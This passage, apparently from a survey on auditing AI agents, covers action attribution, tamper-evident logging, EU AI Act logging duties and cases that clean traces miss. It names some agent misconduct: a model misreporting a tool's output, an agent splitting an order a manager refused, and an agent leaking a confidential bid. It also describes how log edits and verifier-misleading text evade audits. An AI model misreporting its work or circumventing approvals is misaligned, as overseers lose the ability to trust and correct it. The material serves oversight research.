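Auditors also have questions about runs that succeeded. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) defines a task for answering them. The input is the run's history, one action and a question in ordinary language. The output is the source of whatever the question is about, followed by the steps through which it reached the action.

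The earlier step that explains a tool call depends on the question asked, because one call combines several decisions. In one example, an airline agent cancels a reservation. "Which policy led to this tool choice?" leads back to the airline's cancellation rules, while "Where did this argument come from?" leads back to the customer's message, which contained the reservation number. A method that returns only the "most important" step must omit one of these sources.

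Suppose the purchasing agent pays an established supplier. The policy behind the payment is a valid contract, but the account number came from an impostor's email. An auditor who checks only the policy will find nothing wrong. Tracing the account number would lead to the email and could expose the fraud.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, A³Bench, has 1,396 questions about recorded runs from τ²-bench and AgentDojo. They cover the policy behind an action, the origin of an argument, the spread of a failure and the source of unsafe behaviour. A language model drafted the answers and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the sources they both examined.

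The method works without access to the agent's own model. Three small models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, each read the history and compare the actual action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question. For the account number, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number. The method measures how sensitive this comparison is to each part of the history, and gives extra weight to parts that resemble the question. If all three models rank the same step first, the method selects that step. Otherwise, another language model chooses from their top candidates.

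On 1,041 test questions, this approach found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best commercial model tested. It recovered every intermediate step 29.8% of the time, compared with 30.1% for Sonnet. An auditor would therefore usually get the right starting point but not the complete path.

Liu and colleagues also changed the question while keeping the run and the action the same. They scored each ranking by the position of the correct source, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. The average was 0.67 with the original question. When they asked a different question, the average was 0.36 scored against the original answer and 0.70 scored against the new question's answer, so the method's ranking depends on what the auditor asks.

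These answers identify where a policy or a value first appeared in the visible history, but they don't prove that it caused the agent's model to act. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they don't assign responsibility to individuals.

### When the logs are missing or somewhere else

All of these methods need a log that identifies the agents. If only a final document survives, such as a memo recommending 300 desks, an auditor may have to rely on a signal hidden in each agent's choice of words. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called implicit execution tracing. An auditor who holds all the agents' keys moves a window along the text, scores how well each agent's pattern fits, and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

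The method assigned more than four-fifths of the text to the right agent, but finding the agent at fault was much harder. To test this, the researchers removed every agent's name from the Who&When logs and had a judge name the agent responsible for the failure:

| How the judge reads the log | Names intact, no signal | Names removed, no signal | Names removed, signal used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
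| One step at a time | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Repeatedly halving the log | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

The signal clearly recovers some information, but not enough to decide who was at fault. The scores with names intact match those that Zhang and colleagues reported for automatically generated systems. In those systems, picking an agent at random is right 29.1% of the time, so an auditor with a list of the agents would apparently have done slightly better by guessing.

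The method also assumes that every agent cooperates. The researchers did not test it against somebody who removes or forges the signal, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. Even a correct match would not show that the memo caused the order.

Sometimes the logs exist but different companies hold them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) discusses a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In such a case, the affected company can observe the agent's actions, but the vendor that supplies the agent holds the logs that link those actions to an account. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the responsible vendor from the attack traffic, and the link emerged only when two separate investigations were connected. The paper proposes a protocol that would let the affected company send evidence of an interaction to the vendor, which would then find the run that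 produced it.

### The problem of many hands

Even a perfect causal account may not identify anyone who should answer for the result. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the "problem of many hands" to software. When many people each contribute a small part to a harm, it can be hard to find one person who both caused it and made the relevant decision. In the case of the desks, one firm trained the model, another built the stock agent, an employee wrote the request in an unclear format, and the company's finance team set a limit on price but not on quantity. Each could reasonably say that somebody else should have caught the mistake.

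*HANSARD* proposes measuring this for agents by comparing the harm that would disappear if we removed all of them with the harm that would disappear if we removed them one at a time. In the 3–0 vote, removing any one vote prevents nothing but removing all three stops the order, so the gap is as large as it can be. The measure is useful against somebody who splits a forbidden action among redundant agents, because the gap grows as each agent's own effect falls towards zero. It still doesn't identify who should answer for the harm in that gap.

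### Four requirements that can conflict

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some teams of people and agents no division of responsibility can be satisfactory. Shah and Kathrotia cite the result as a limit on what auditing can achieve. It has four requirements for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

- Attributability: only those who had a causal effect on the outcome receive a share.
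- Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies when people and agents form a loop. For example, a manager sets budgets using one agent's forecasts, a second agent negotiates prices within those budgets, and the first agent adjusts its forecasts to the results. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that each agent's behaviour mixes a policy aligned with its human supervisor and a policy of its own, and that the loop settles into a stable state. They also assume that a person or agent in the loop can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they affect it.

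They then measure each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how far it acts on its own policy, and how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Let $\hat\Lambda$ be the lowest result among the agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes, which only the $n$ members of the loop can affect, no member's foresight exceeds $1-\hat\Lambda$. Under the foreseeability requirement, the shares $\rho_i$ then satisfy

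$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i \le n(1-\hat\Lambda)$$

If $\hat\Lambda > 1 - 1/n$, the right-hand side is below 1 and the shares can't add up to 100%. In the budget loop, $n=3$ and the threshold is about 0.67. With $\hat\Lambda = 0.7$, each member's share is at most 30%, so at least 10% can't be assigned to any member.

The proof doesn't establish the threshold as stated, because its limit on foresight can't hold for every outcome that depends on the loop. Suppose the budget loop can end each quarter either over budget or within budget. The manager's probabilities for the two results must add up to 100%, but with $\hat\Lambda=0.7$ the limit allows no more than 30% for each. Even a manager who can't predict what the agents will do may know that overspending is likely.

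The foreseeability requirement also causes a problem when no AI is involved. If a buyer working alone skips a check, and skipping it leads to a loss one time in a hundred, the buyer's share of responsibility can be at most 1%. Nobody else contributed, so the other 99% is assigned to no one. The conflict seems to come mainly from treating the probability of a harm as a ceiling on responsibility for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested 3,000 simulated teams, but they calculated the unassigned share from the same formula, so the tests don't address this problem. They acknowledge that the tests check the model's internal consistency, not whether it fits real systems.

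The requirements can still pull against each other in practice, and giving up any of them has a cost:

| Requirement given up | What this permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Naming the facilities director in advance | The director may answer for an order they couldn't have stopped |
| Foreseeability | Making the company pay for any harm its agents cause | Companies pay for accidents that nobody could have predicted, and may avoid useful systems |
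| Non-vacuity | Giving many people tiny shares | Nobody has much reason to prevent the next failure |
| Completeness | Leaving part of the responsibility unassigned | The injured party bears that part, unless insurance covers it |

Dropping non-vacuity would not remove the contradiction, because the proof doesn't use it. Relaxing completeness only raises the threshold, for example from 0.67 to 0.7 for three members if the shares must total just 90%. A company could also keep all four requirements and change the system, by having people approve more of the agents' actions or by breaking the loop, but this would slow the work.

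Another possibility is to hold a group jointly responsible. Courts already do this through joint and several liability, under which an injured party can recover the whole loss from any one of the defendants. That protects the injured party, but the defendants still have to divide the cost among themselves.

Nissenbaum favoured strict liability for some software, which drops the requirement that the harm be foreseeable. Within a company, it seems more practical to relax the requirement that the outcome be attributable to the person who answers for it, and to name that person before the agent runs. This is fair only if that person has the power to limit or stop the agent, and someone takes over when they are on holiday. None of Besanson's five fields for a constraint identifies this person, so a company would have to add a field.

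## Can the record be trusted as evidence?

The checks so far all depend on the trace still containing what the harness wrote. But someone with access to the log could change the €62,000 order in case B to €48,000, and the trace would then contain an order that needed no approval. To rely on a trace, an auditor has to know who wrote each entry, who could have changed it since, and whether anything would expose a change.

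### Who writes the record

An agent's own account of a run is weak evidence, because a model that makes a mistake may also misreport it. In an example from *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), a model reports that a tool returned five results when it returned three. The software that ran the tool has the actual output, so it can issue a signed receipt that shows the mismatch. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every record for much the same reason.

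The harness also has to keep its records where the agent can't change them. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. The paper recommends giving write access only to the software that runs the agent.

The record is the company's account of its own agent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in all of them. Even without tampering, the record can be incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls never ran, so they had no effect on the outside world,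 but an auditor can't tell from the record that the model attempted them.

Careful reading doesn't make up for having only one writer. Dai and colleagues made a single change to each of 115 records and asked three language models, and a panel of people, whether each copy was altered:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
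| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The researchers then kept a second log outside the harness, at the points where the harness called the model and acted on its environment. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

The service that receives a call is even better placed to write the record, because it is independent of both the agent and the company running it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service sign a receipt of what it observed, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. For the purchasing agent, the supplier's ordering system would sign the amount it received. There is no receipt if the agent uses a service that doesn't take part, and a service that colludes with the company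 can sign a false one. Figuera also admits that services have no reason to issue receipts today. Suppliers may be an exception, since most already send order confirmations.

### Protecting three records

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions. It stops an agent or an ordinary user from altering the record, but an administrator who controls the storage may be able to turn the restriction off.

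A hash chain makes changes detectable instead of trying to prevent them. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Each record stores the fingerprint of the record before it, so the fingerprint of record $r_i$ depends on all the earlier ones:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

In a toy version with three purchase orders, each fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 10, adding the order's amount in thousands of euros, and dividing by 97.

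| Record | Amount | Previous fingerprint, stored in the record | Fingerprint of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €62,000 | 0 | 62 |
| 2 | €12,000 | 62 | 50 |
| 3 | €30,000 | 50 | 45 |

If somebody changes the first amount to €48,000, that record's fingerprint becomes 48. The second record still contains 62, so the change is obvious. The intruder can correct the second record, but its own fingerprint then becomes 7, which doesn't match the 50 in the third record. After another correction the whole chain is consistent again and ends in 3. Only somebody who had kept the original 45 would notice. (Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed so that nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint. With the toy function this is easy.)

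The chain is weakest at its end, where an intruder can tamper with a record without rebuilding anything. No later record contains the fingerprint of record 3, so the intruder could change that record's amount without causing a mismatch. Deleting the record would leave two records that still form a valid chain.

Digital signatures make rebuilding harder. The harness signs each fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key can't sign the new ending, 3, but the company has the key and can. The company can also delete the third record and present the genuine signature on 50, so the auditor still needs a copy of 45 from somewhere else.

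Nian and colleagues rank these mechanisms on a scale of integrity strength:

| Level | Mechanism | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Any change |
| 1 | Append-only storage | Deleting or reordering entries | Changes by whoever controls the storage |
| 2 | Hash chain | Changing an entry without rebuilding the later ones | Rebuilding the chain; changing or removing the end |
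| 3 | Signatures | Changes by anyone without the key | Rewriting by the key's holder; removing the end |

The scale ranks mechanisms regardless of who controls them. A company's signed log reaches level 3 even if the company holds the signing key, but an auditor who suspects the company might reasonably prefer a plain list of orders kept by the supplier.

### What a valid signature doesn't establish

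No level on this scale guarantees that an entry is true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and had the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced, but the hash chain passed verification in all 28.

Calls that were never recorded don't break a hash chain either, and an auditor has to look for them in a second log. Zhao and colleagues prove that no combination of signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the company's own entries can reveal such omissions. Unless an independent log contains the violation, a month in which every action complied and an otherwise identical month with one extra violation that the company never recorded leave the auditor with the same records. Any method that passes the first month must also pass the second, so no method can judge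 both correctly. The proof assumes that the company may omit actions but never invents them, which if anything favours the company.

A signature also can't show whether a log was changed before it was signed. If the company leaves its log unprotected throughout March and signs it on the 31st, the signature shows only that the log hasn't changed since then. Nian and colleagues therefore say that auditors can't strengthen a record's integrity retroactively.

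Even a short delay between an event and its protected log entry can matter. *Faster Yet Safer*, a paper on operating-system logs, points out that this delay grows when the system is busy. An intruder can therefore cause a burst of events, take control of the machine, and alter the entries about the intrusion before they become tamper-proof.

### Auditing an untrusted logger

Computer scientists have long studied logs whose keeper may be dishonest, and a standard reference is *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009). In its model, an untrusted logger builds and signs the log. Each time the logger adds an event, it must publish a commitment, which is a signed fingerprint of the whole log so far. Auditors can then demand a membership proof, which shows that a particular event is in the log, or an incremental proof, which shows that a newer commitment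 covers everything an older one did, so the logger can't switch to a different history undetected.

With an ordinary hash chain, both proofs require the auditor to go through every event in between. Crosby and Wallach arrange the fingerprints in a tree. The logger combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, covers every event. To check one event, the auditor needs only the neighbouring fingerprint at each level of the tree. A tree for 80 million events has about 27 levels, and the proof takes 3 KB, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than a purchasing agent would produce.

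The method works only if auditors ask for the proofs. If the logger knows that nobody will audit an event, it can alter it without being detected. The logger could also show different histories to different auditors, so the auditors have to compare the commitments they receive, and at least one of them must be honest. The logged events may still be nonsense, because the tree does not check what a client submits.

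### Measured costs and tests

For agents, the most detailed cost figures come from Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their prototype records each tool call together with the rules checked, any approval and the result. They added one layer of protection at a time and measured 10,000 simulated events:

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
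|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 |
| Structured records | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 |
| With a tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With outside anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the system "adds" the larger figures, but their results show that these are totals. The longer times at the 99th percentile come from building a tree and signing its root after every hundredth event. On 38 events from five real runs of SWE-agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds to the median. Both delays are negligible next to a model's response time. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 events would take up about 51 MB.

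Anchoring means giving a fingerprint to somebody outside the company, here by publishing it on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the fees. Smaller batches cost more but leave an intruder less time to tamper before the next anchor. At one event per second, that time is up to 100 seconds with batches of 100 and up to 10 seconds with batches of 10.

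They also tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only the change to the last event each time, as in the toy example. Adding the trees exposed all ten of each. When they built a second, internally consistent version of the log, only the anchored fingerprints exposed it. These results follow from the design. The edits and deletions also seem to simulate a careless intruder, since one who rebuilt every fingerprint would have escaped detection by the chain at any position.

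A company probably doesn't need a blockchain to audit its own purchasing. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider chained logs on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and recommend public anchoring only when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral third party. The company could email the log's latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every evening at almost no cost. The remaining risk would be that someone changes that day's records before the email goes out.

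### IETF drafts on audit records

The IETF has no standard for agent audit records yet, but several drafts propose one. In Sato's draft, an enforcement component writes an append-only, signed event log and a signed summary when each session closes. Nobody may suppress or change these records. The draft also covers changes to an agent's authority. The current version is dated 18 August 2026 and expires on 18 February 2027.

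The strength of that rule depends on the setup. At the draft's lowest conformance level, the enforcement component can be a software library inside the company's own application, with a key that the application manages. A company that controls the application could remove the library. The higher levels require an isolated process, or hardware that can prove which software it is running. Every level has a single writer, so Dai and colleagues' objection applies too.

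The draft also shows how easily a detail can weaken this protection. Its quick hash of each entry covers only six fields, including the decision and the time, and Sato warns against treating it as protection for the whole entry. A separate tree covers the event records. In the previous version, when a level of that tree had an odd number of items, the software repeated the last one to make a pair. The three purchase orders above would therefore have had the same root as a list that included the €30,000 order twice. The August version fixes this. Agent Flight Recorder still pads its trees by repeating the last item, but its sequence numbers should expose a repeated record.

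An IETF working group has a broader draft, the AI Identity Management System. According to Zhao and colleagues, it requires tamper-evident audit records, but its seven minimum fields omit the arguments that determine an action's effect. A purchasing log could meet this minimum, with any alteration detectable, and still omit the amount of every order.

### Duties to log and to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, and Articles 19 and 26 require the logs to be kept. Article 19 applies to the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation using it. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

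None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were late. The later dates for Article 12 apply to all three articles, because the postponement covers all of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The duties will start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in Annex III areas such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into Annex I products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

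An ordinary purchasing agent probably isn't a high-risk system, since buying office supplies isn't among the Annex III uses. The sample specification names Article 14, on human oversight, as the source of its approval rule, so the company should check whether that article applies. If it doesn't, the company may well want to keep the rule as its own policy.

Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or signatures either. More detailed logging standards are being developed. In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues found that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

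### Personal data in the log

A log detailed enough to audit will often contain personal data. The purchasing trace could include the name of the manager who approved an order, a contact at the supplier, and a sole trader's bank account. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to hold only the personal data necessary for their purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. In some cases people can also have their data erased, which is a problem if erasing a record breaks the chain.

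The easiest way to reduce the conflict is to work out which fields the rules need and record only those. Zhao and colleagues recommend this for the independent log in particular. An auditor testing the approval rule needs the amount and the approver's identity, but not the conversation in which the office manager asked for chairs.

Companies can also replace identifiers with hashes. An ordinary hash offers little protection for a staff number, because anybody can hash every possible number and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The company can still link a keyed hash to a person, so the hash may count as personal data. They keep text that reviewers need to read, such as tool arguments, in an encrypted or access-controlled store.

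Agent Flight Recorder takes the separation further by chaining only fingerprints and a few details such as the tool's name and the time. It stores the content elsewhere and encrypts each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three orders out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and cannot read the rest. To erase an event, the company destroys its key, which leaves the chain intact.

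Deleting one event's key achieves nothing, because the software calculates it from a key for the whole batch and the company can calculate it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the company must destroy or replace the batch key, but simply destroying it could make the other 99 events unreadable too. The company could also apparently recreate the batch key from the master secret it comes from. Using a separate random key for each event would avoid both problems, but the company would have to store more keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, which they say depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy, and whether the remaining details can identify someone.

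With Crosby and Wallach's tree, the logger can also delete old events under an agreed policy and prove that it deleted nothing else. A company could remove routine supplier lookups after six months while keeping orders for longer. Once an event's content is deleted, though, any rule that depends on that content becomes undecidable for that event.

### Logs held by several organisations

When an agent works with other companies' systems, each company may hold only part of the trace. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that investigators may need to combine logs to understand how several agents interacted.

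Suppose the purchasing agent asks a furniture dealer's agent to find and order chairs. The company records the request, and the dealer records the order. In Agent Flight Recorder, the dealer's record would include the fingerprint of the company's request. If they later disagree about what the company asked for, an auditor with both logs can check which request the dealer's agent received, even if the company has since changed its copy.

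An auditor with only one of the logs has a fingerprint but not the text behind it. Anchoring the fingerprint proves that a record existed but doesn't make its content recoverable. The AI Act's retention duties may not help either, since they cover only logs under a provider's or deployer's own control. The company's contract with the dealer should therefore specify which records each side keeps, for how long, and who can ask to see them.

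## Where the inference from a clean trace to good behaviour fails

Suppose a month of the purchasing agent's records passes all four of Besanson's checks. A manager might conclude that the agent behaved as it should, but that conclusion needs five premises:

1. The trace is complete.
2. Its entries are true.
3. The tests detect the violations they are supposed to detect.
4. The specification captures the obligation behind each rule.
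5. The obligation concerns something that a trace can show.

Matching the trace against a second log helps establish that it is complete, and a record kept by someone outside the company helps establish that it is true. A company with perfect records can still fail on the other three points.

### Violations that a test misses

Suppose the agent orders machine parts from a British supplier for £45,000. At €1.16 to the pound, that is €52,200, which is above the €50,000 threshold, so the order needs a manager's approval. The harness ignores the currency, compares 45,000 with 50,000, and records that it tested the approval rule and that the rule did not fire.

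The order passes all four checks. The record shows that the harness evaluated the rule before the action, which satisfies the coverage and placement checks. The response check covers only constraints that fired, and none did. The attribution check covers who placed the order, not what it cost. An auditor who repeats the test on the recorded amount gets the same wrong answer, because repeating a test shows whether the harness ran it correctly, not whether the test itself is right. The supplier's invoice would reveal the error.

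If a company counts violations by how often a rule fired, a test that misses more violations also makes the company's statistics look better. Besanson could count the missed orders in the simulation only because the simulator held the true amount of every order.

How much a clean result is worth therefore depends on the tests' error rates. Let $p$ be the share of runs that went wrong, $d$ the share of those that the tests flag, and $f$ the share of harmless runs that they flag. Among the unflagged runs, the share that went wrong is

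$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

The replay of recorded AgentDojo runs by Kekatos and colleagues supplies values for $d$ and $f$. The rates varied widely by type of task. The last column assumes that one run in 100 contains a successful attack:

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Attacks among unflagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% | 0.43% |
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% | 0.13% |
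| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% | 0.94% |

A clean result on a travel task lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.94%. A clean banking run is better evidence, but the rules also flag four-fifths of harmless banking runs, and somebody would have to review those. These figures are rough because the replay included few harmless runs.

A company can estimate its own miss rate by planting known violations in a test copy of the system. If it plants 300 and the tests catch them all, the miss rate for violations of that type is probably below 1%. Real violations may look different, though. A company that plants only orders in euros doesn't learn its miss rate for orders in pounds. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found this problem in the data for *CatchBench*, their benchmark for methods of auditing agents. Part of the benchmark tests whether a method can identify the tools an agent doesn't need for its task.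 In one of six sources of data, the necessary tool always came first in the list. A rule that flagged every tool but the first found all 510 unnecessary tools with no false alarms, without using their names or permissions. The team also planted faults in recorded runs, and a simple check for marks left by the editing found one set of them perfectly. They gave the planted faults no weight in their conclusions.

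### A refused order in two halves

In case F, every test works correctly. The agent proposes an €80,000 order, a manager denies it, and two €40,000 orders follow. In this example, all three orders involve the same established supplier, and spending over the previous 24 hours was €210,000.

| Event | Approval rule (€50,000 or more) | 24-hour total afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for €80,000 | Fires | €210,000 | Manager denies it; no order |
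| First order for €40,000 | Does not fire | €250,000 | Order goes out |
| Second order for €40,000 | Does not fire | €290,000 | Order goes out |

The harness followed the specification at each step, so the trace passes, but the company has spent the €80,000 that its manager refused to spend. The company wanted a person to decide on large commitments but wrote a test that checks the size of each order. The spending cap adds orders together, but its limit is €500,000, and Besanson's sample rule keeps a separate total for each principal.

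The company could instead require approval once orders to one supplier reach €50,000 in a week. The first €40,000 order would still go through, and only the second would trigger the rule. To catch both, the rule has to connect them to the refusal, for example by requiring approval for every order from that supplier for the next 30 days. The agent could then buy from two other suppliers. A rule about "similar goods" would cover that, but the company would have to define "similar" in a way a machine can test.

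Stricter rules also create more work. Five orders to one supplier, each of the average size in Besanson's simulation, would trigger the weekly rule. A company with a few regular suppliers might have to send much of its routine purchasing to a manager.

The trace also doesn't show whether the agent did anything wrong. If the manager thought €80,000 was too much for one month, the first order may have been acceptable but not the second. If the manager distrusted the supplier, the agent should not have placed either order. A record that contains only "denied" doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the approval form should have a field for the reason.

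### Auditable but not compliant

Besanson doesn't claim that a conforming system is lawful or safe. Conformity means that somebody can check the trace against the specification. If the specification is legally incorrect, a system whose traces satisfy it is "auditable but not compliant". The framework also doesn't make a system safe if its tests fail to describe the harmful actions.

A specification that was right when the company wrote it can also become wrong. Besanson gives the example of a test based on a 2024 reading of the AI Act's article on human oversight. If courts later interpret the article differently, the traces will still look clean. Besanson therefore recommends that each test have an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a history of changes. An auditor can then find out which version applied to an order and whether anybody has reviewed it since the law changed,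 but not whether the reviewers understood the law.

Besanson argues that a checkable record of an agent following the wrong rule is still useful, because a company can correct a violation of a declared rule, whereas a failure that appears as an unexplained anomaly "can only be apologized for". This is persuasive for case B, where the auditor can identify the rule, the time and the agent's failure to wait for an answer. It is less persuasive for case F, where the agent broke no declared rule and the first sign of trouble may come when a manager recognises an invoice.

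The trace is still useful after the complaint, because the company can write a rule about split orders and run it over last year's traces to find other examples. This works only if the harness recorded refused requests and the old traces contain the fields the rule needs.

### Requirements that compare several runs

A single trace can't show whether an agent followed a rule that depends on comparing runs, and Schneider showed that no monitor of a single run can enforce such a rule either. For example, the company might require that nothing the purchasing agent says while negotiating with supplier B depend on a confidential bid it received earlier from supplier A.

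Consider two possible agents. One always offers B the budgeted price of €40,000. The other offers B €1,000 less than A's bid.

| A's bid | Offer to B from the agent that uses the budget | Offer to B from the agent that uses A's bid |
|---|---|---|
| €41,000 | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| €45,000 | €40,000 | €44,000 |

If A bids €41,000, both agents read the same bid and make the same offer. Their tool calls are identical, even though only one of them is leaking A's price. The auditor has to vary A's bid to find out which.

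Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2010) gave such requirements their name. An ordinary property, such as "no large order without an earlier approval", divides individual runs into those that comply and those that don't. A hyperproperty applies to a whole set of runs. If $T$ is the set of all runs that the agent could produce, the company's requirement is roughly

$$\forall \tau_1,\tau_2 \in T:\quad \tau_1 =_{\text{in}} \tau_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \tau_1 =_{\text{out}} \tau_2$$

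Here $=_{\text{in}}$ means that the two runs had the same inputs apart from A's bid, and $=_{\text{out}}$ means that B received the same messages. The two rows of the table are enough to show that the second agent breaks the requirement. Showing that the first agent meets it is harder, because the agent might behave differently for a bid nobody has tried.

An agent built on a language model may offer €40,000 one day and €39,500 the next on the same inputs, so a tester has to run each version many times and compare the patterns in the results.

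A company can use a stricter rule that can be checked from a single trace, such as "send B no messages after reading A's bid". An agent that obeys this rule can't pass A's price to B in a message, unless it could learn the price another way. But the rule also forbids the harmless offer of €40,000 and most of the negotiation. That restriction may be justified for a very sensitive bid. Otherwise, the company could give the negotiation to an agent that never receives A's bid.

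### Duties left undone

Besanson's checks examine each recorded call in turn, so they pass an agent that does nothing, even if the trace is complete and doing nothing was wrong.

Suppose company policy requires an agent to cancel open orders with any supplier that appears on a sanctions list. A supplier is added to the list on Monday, and the agent takes no action all week. If the trace contains Monday's notice, an auditor can detect the failure by checking that every notice leads to a cancellation within a day. If the notice went to a mailbox that the agent never opened, the trace contains neither the notice nor a cancellation, so this check finds nothing wrong. The auditor then needs an outside record of when the agent should have acted, in this case the dated sanctions list.

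A missing entry could also mean that the agent did its duty but nobody recorded it. A harness can reduce this ambiguity for routine duties by writing an entry every time, such as "checked the sanctions list at 09:00, no matches". Gaps are then easy to notice.

A check that runs before each action can't make an agent take a required action it has skipped, such as a sanctions check or an overdue payment to a supplier. A timer that starts the sanctions check would be more useful.

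### Requirements about meaning

In the opening scenario of Nian and colleagues, the email disclosed something it should not have. Suppose the rule was "do not reveal who the customer is", and the agent left out the customer's name and account number but described the customer as the only dentist in a certain village. A search for names and numbers would find nothing, but anyone who lives nearby could identify the dentist. Whether the email reveals the customer depends on what its recipient already knows, which the trace does not record.

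Kekatos and colleagues exclude rules about the meaning of free text from their method. At most, their monitor could flag that the email was sent. Nian and colleagues suggest a structural rule that could stand in for the real one. It forbids outside calls after the agent has read a certain class of data, unless the data has gone through a cleaning step. A machine can check that the cleaning program ran, but not that it removed everything a reader could use to identify the customer.

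Alternatively, a language model can read the email. Besanson advises against asking a second model during a run whether an action is acceptable, because this slows every step and the second model's answers are as unpredictable as the first's. An auditor who reads the trace afterwards has more time. But according to *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which presents a model-based verifier for agents' work, the model that checks the evidence can accept unsupported claims, and the agent's own text can mislead it. Even when the evidence is correct, readers can disagree about how to interpret the requirement. A company that relies on such a judge should measure how often it misses a disclosure, as it would for the test on order amounts.

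### What 456 customer-service runs leave unproved

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined how far several checking methods get when an auditor combines them. The data are 456 recorded runs from the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, in which a Claude model from early 2025 helps a simulated customer with a phone problem. Huang added the methods one at a time:

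| Method added | What it examines | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own score | Whether the run reached the required result | 231 |
| Rule checker | Whether the agent followed 19 written rules | 391 |
| Support check | Whether the agent's own observations supported its repair claims and data sales | 401 |
| Early-warning model | Whether the run resembles failed ones | 407 |

The benchmark checked only for the required result, so it missed rule violations. Of the 225 runs it scored as successes, 160 broke at least one rule. Not all of these violations are serious, and four of the rules depend on information about the fault that the agent didn't have. But in 22 of the successful runs, the agent read that a phone line's contract had ended and then restored the line, which the policy forbids.

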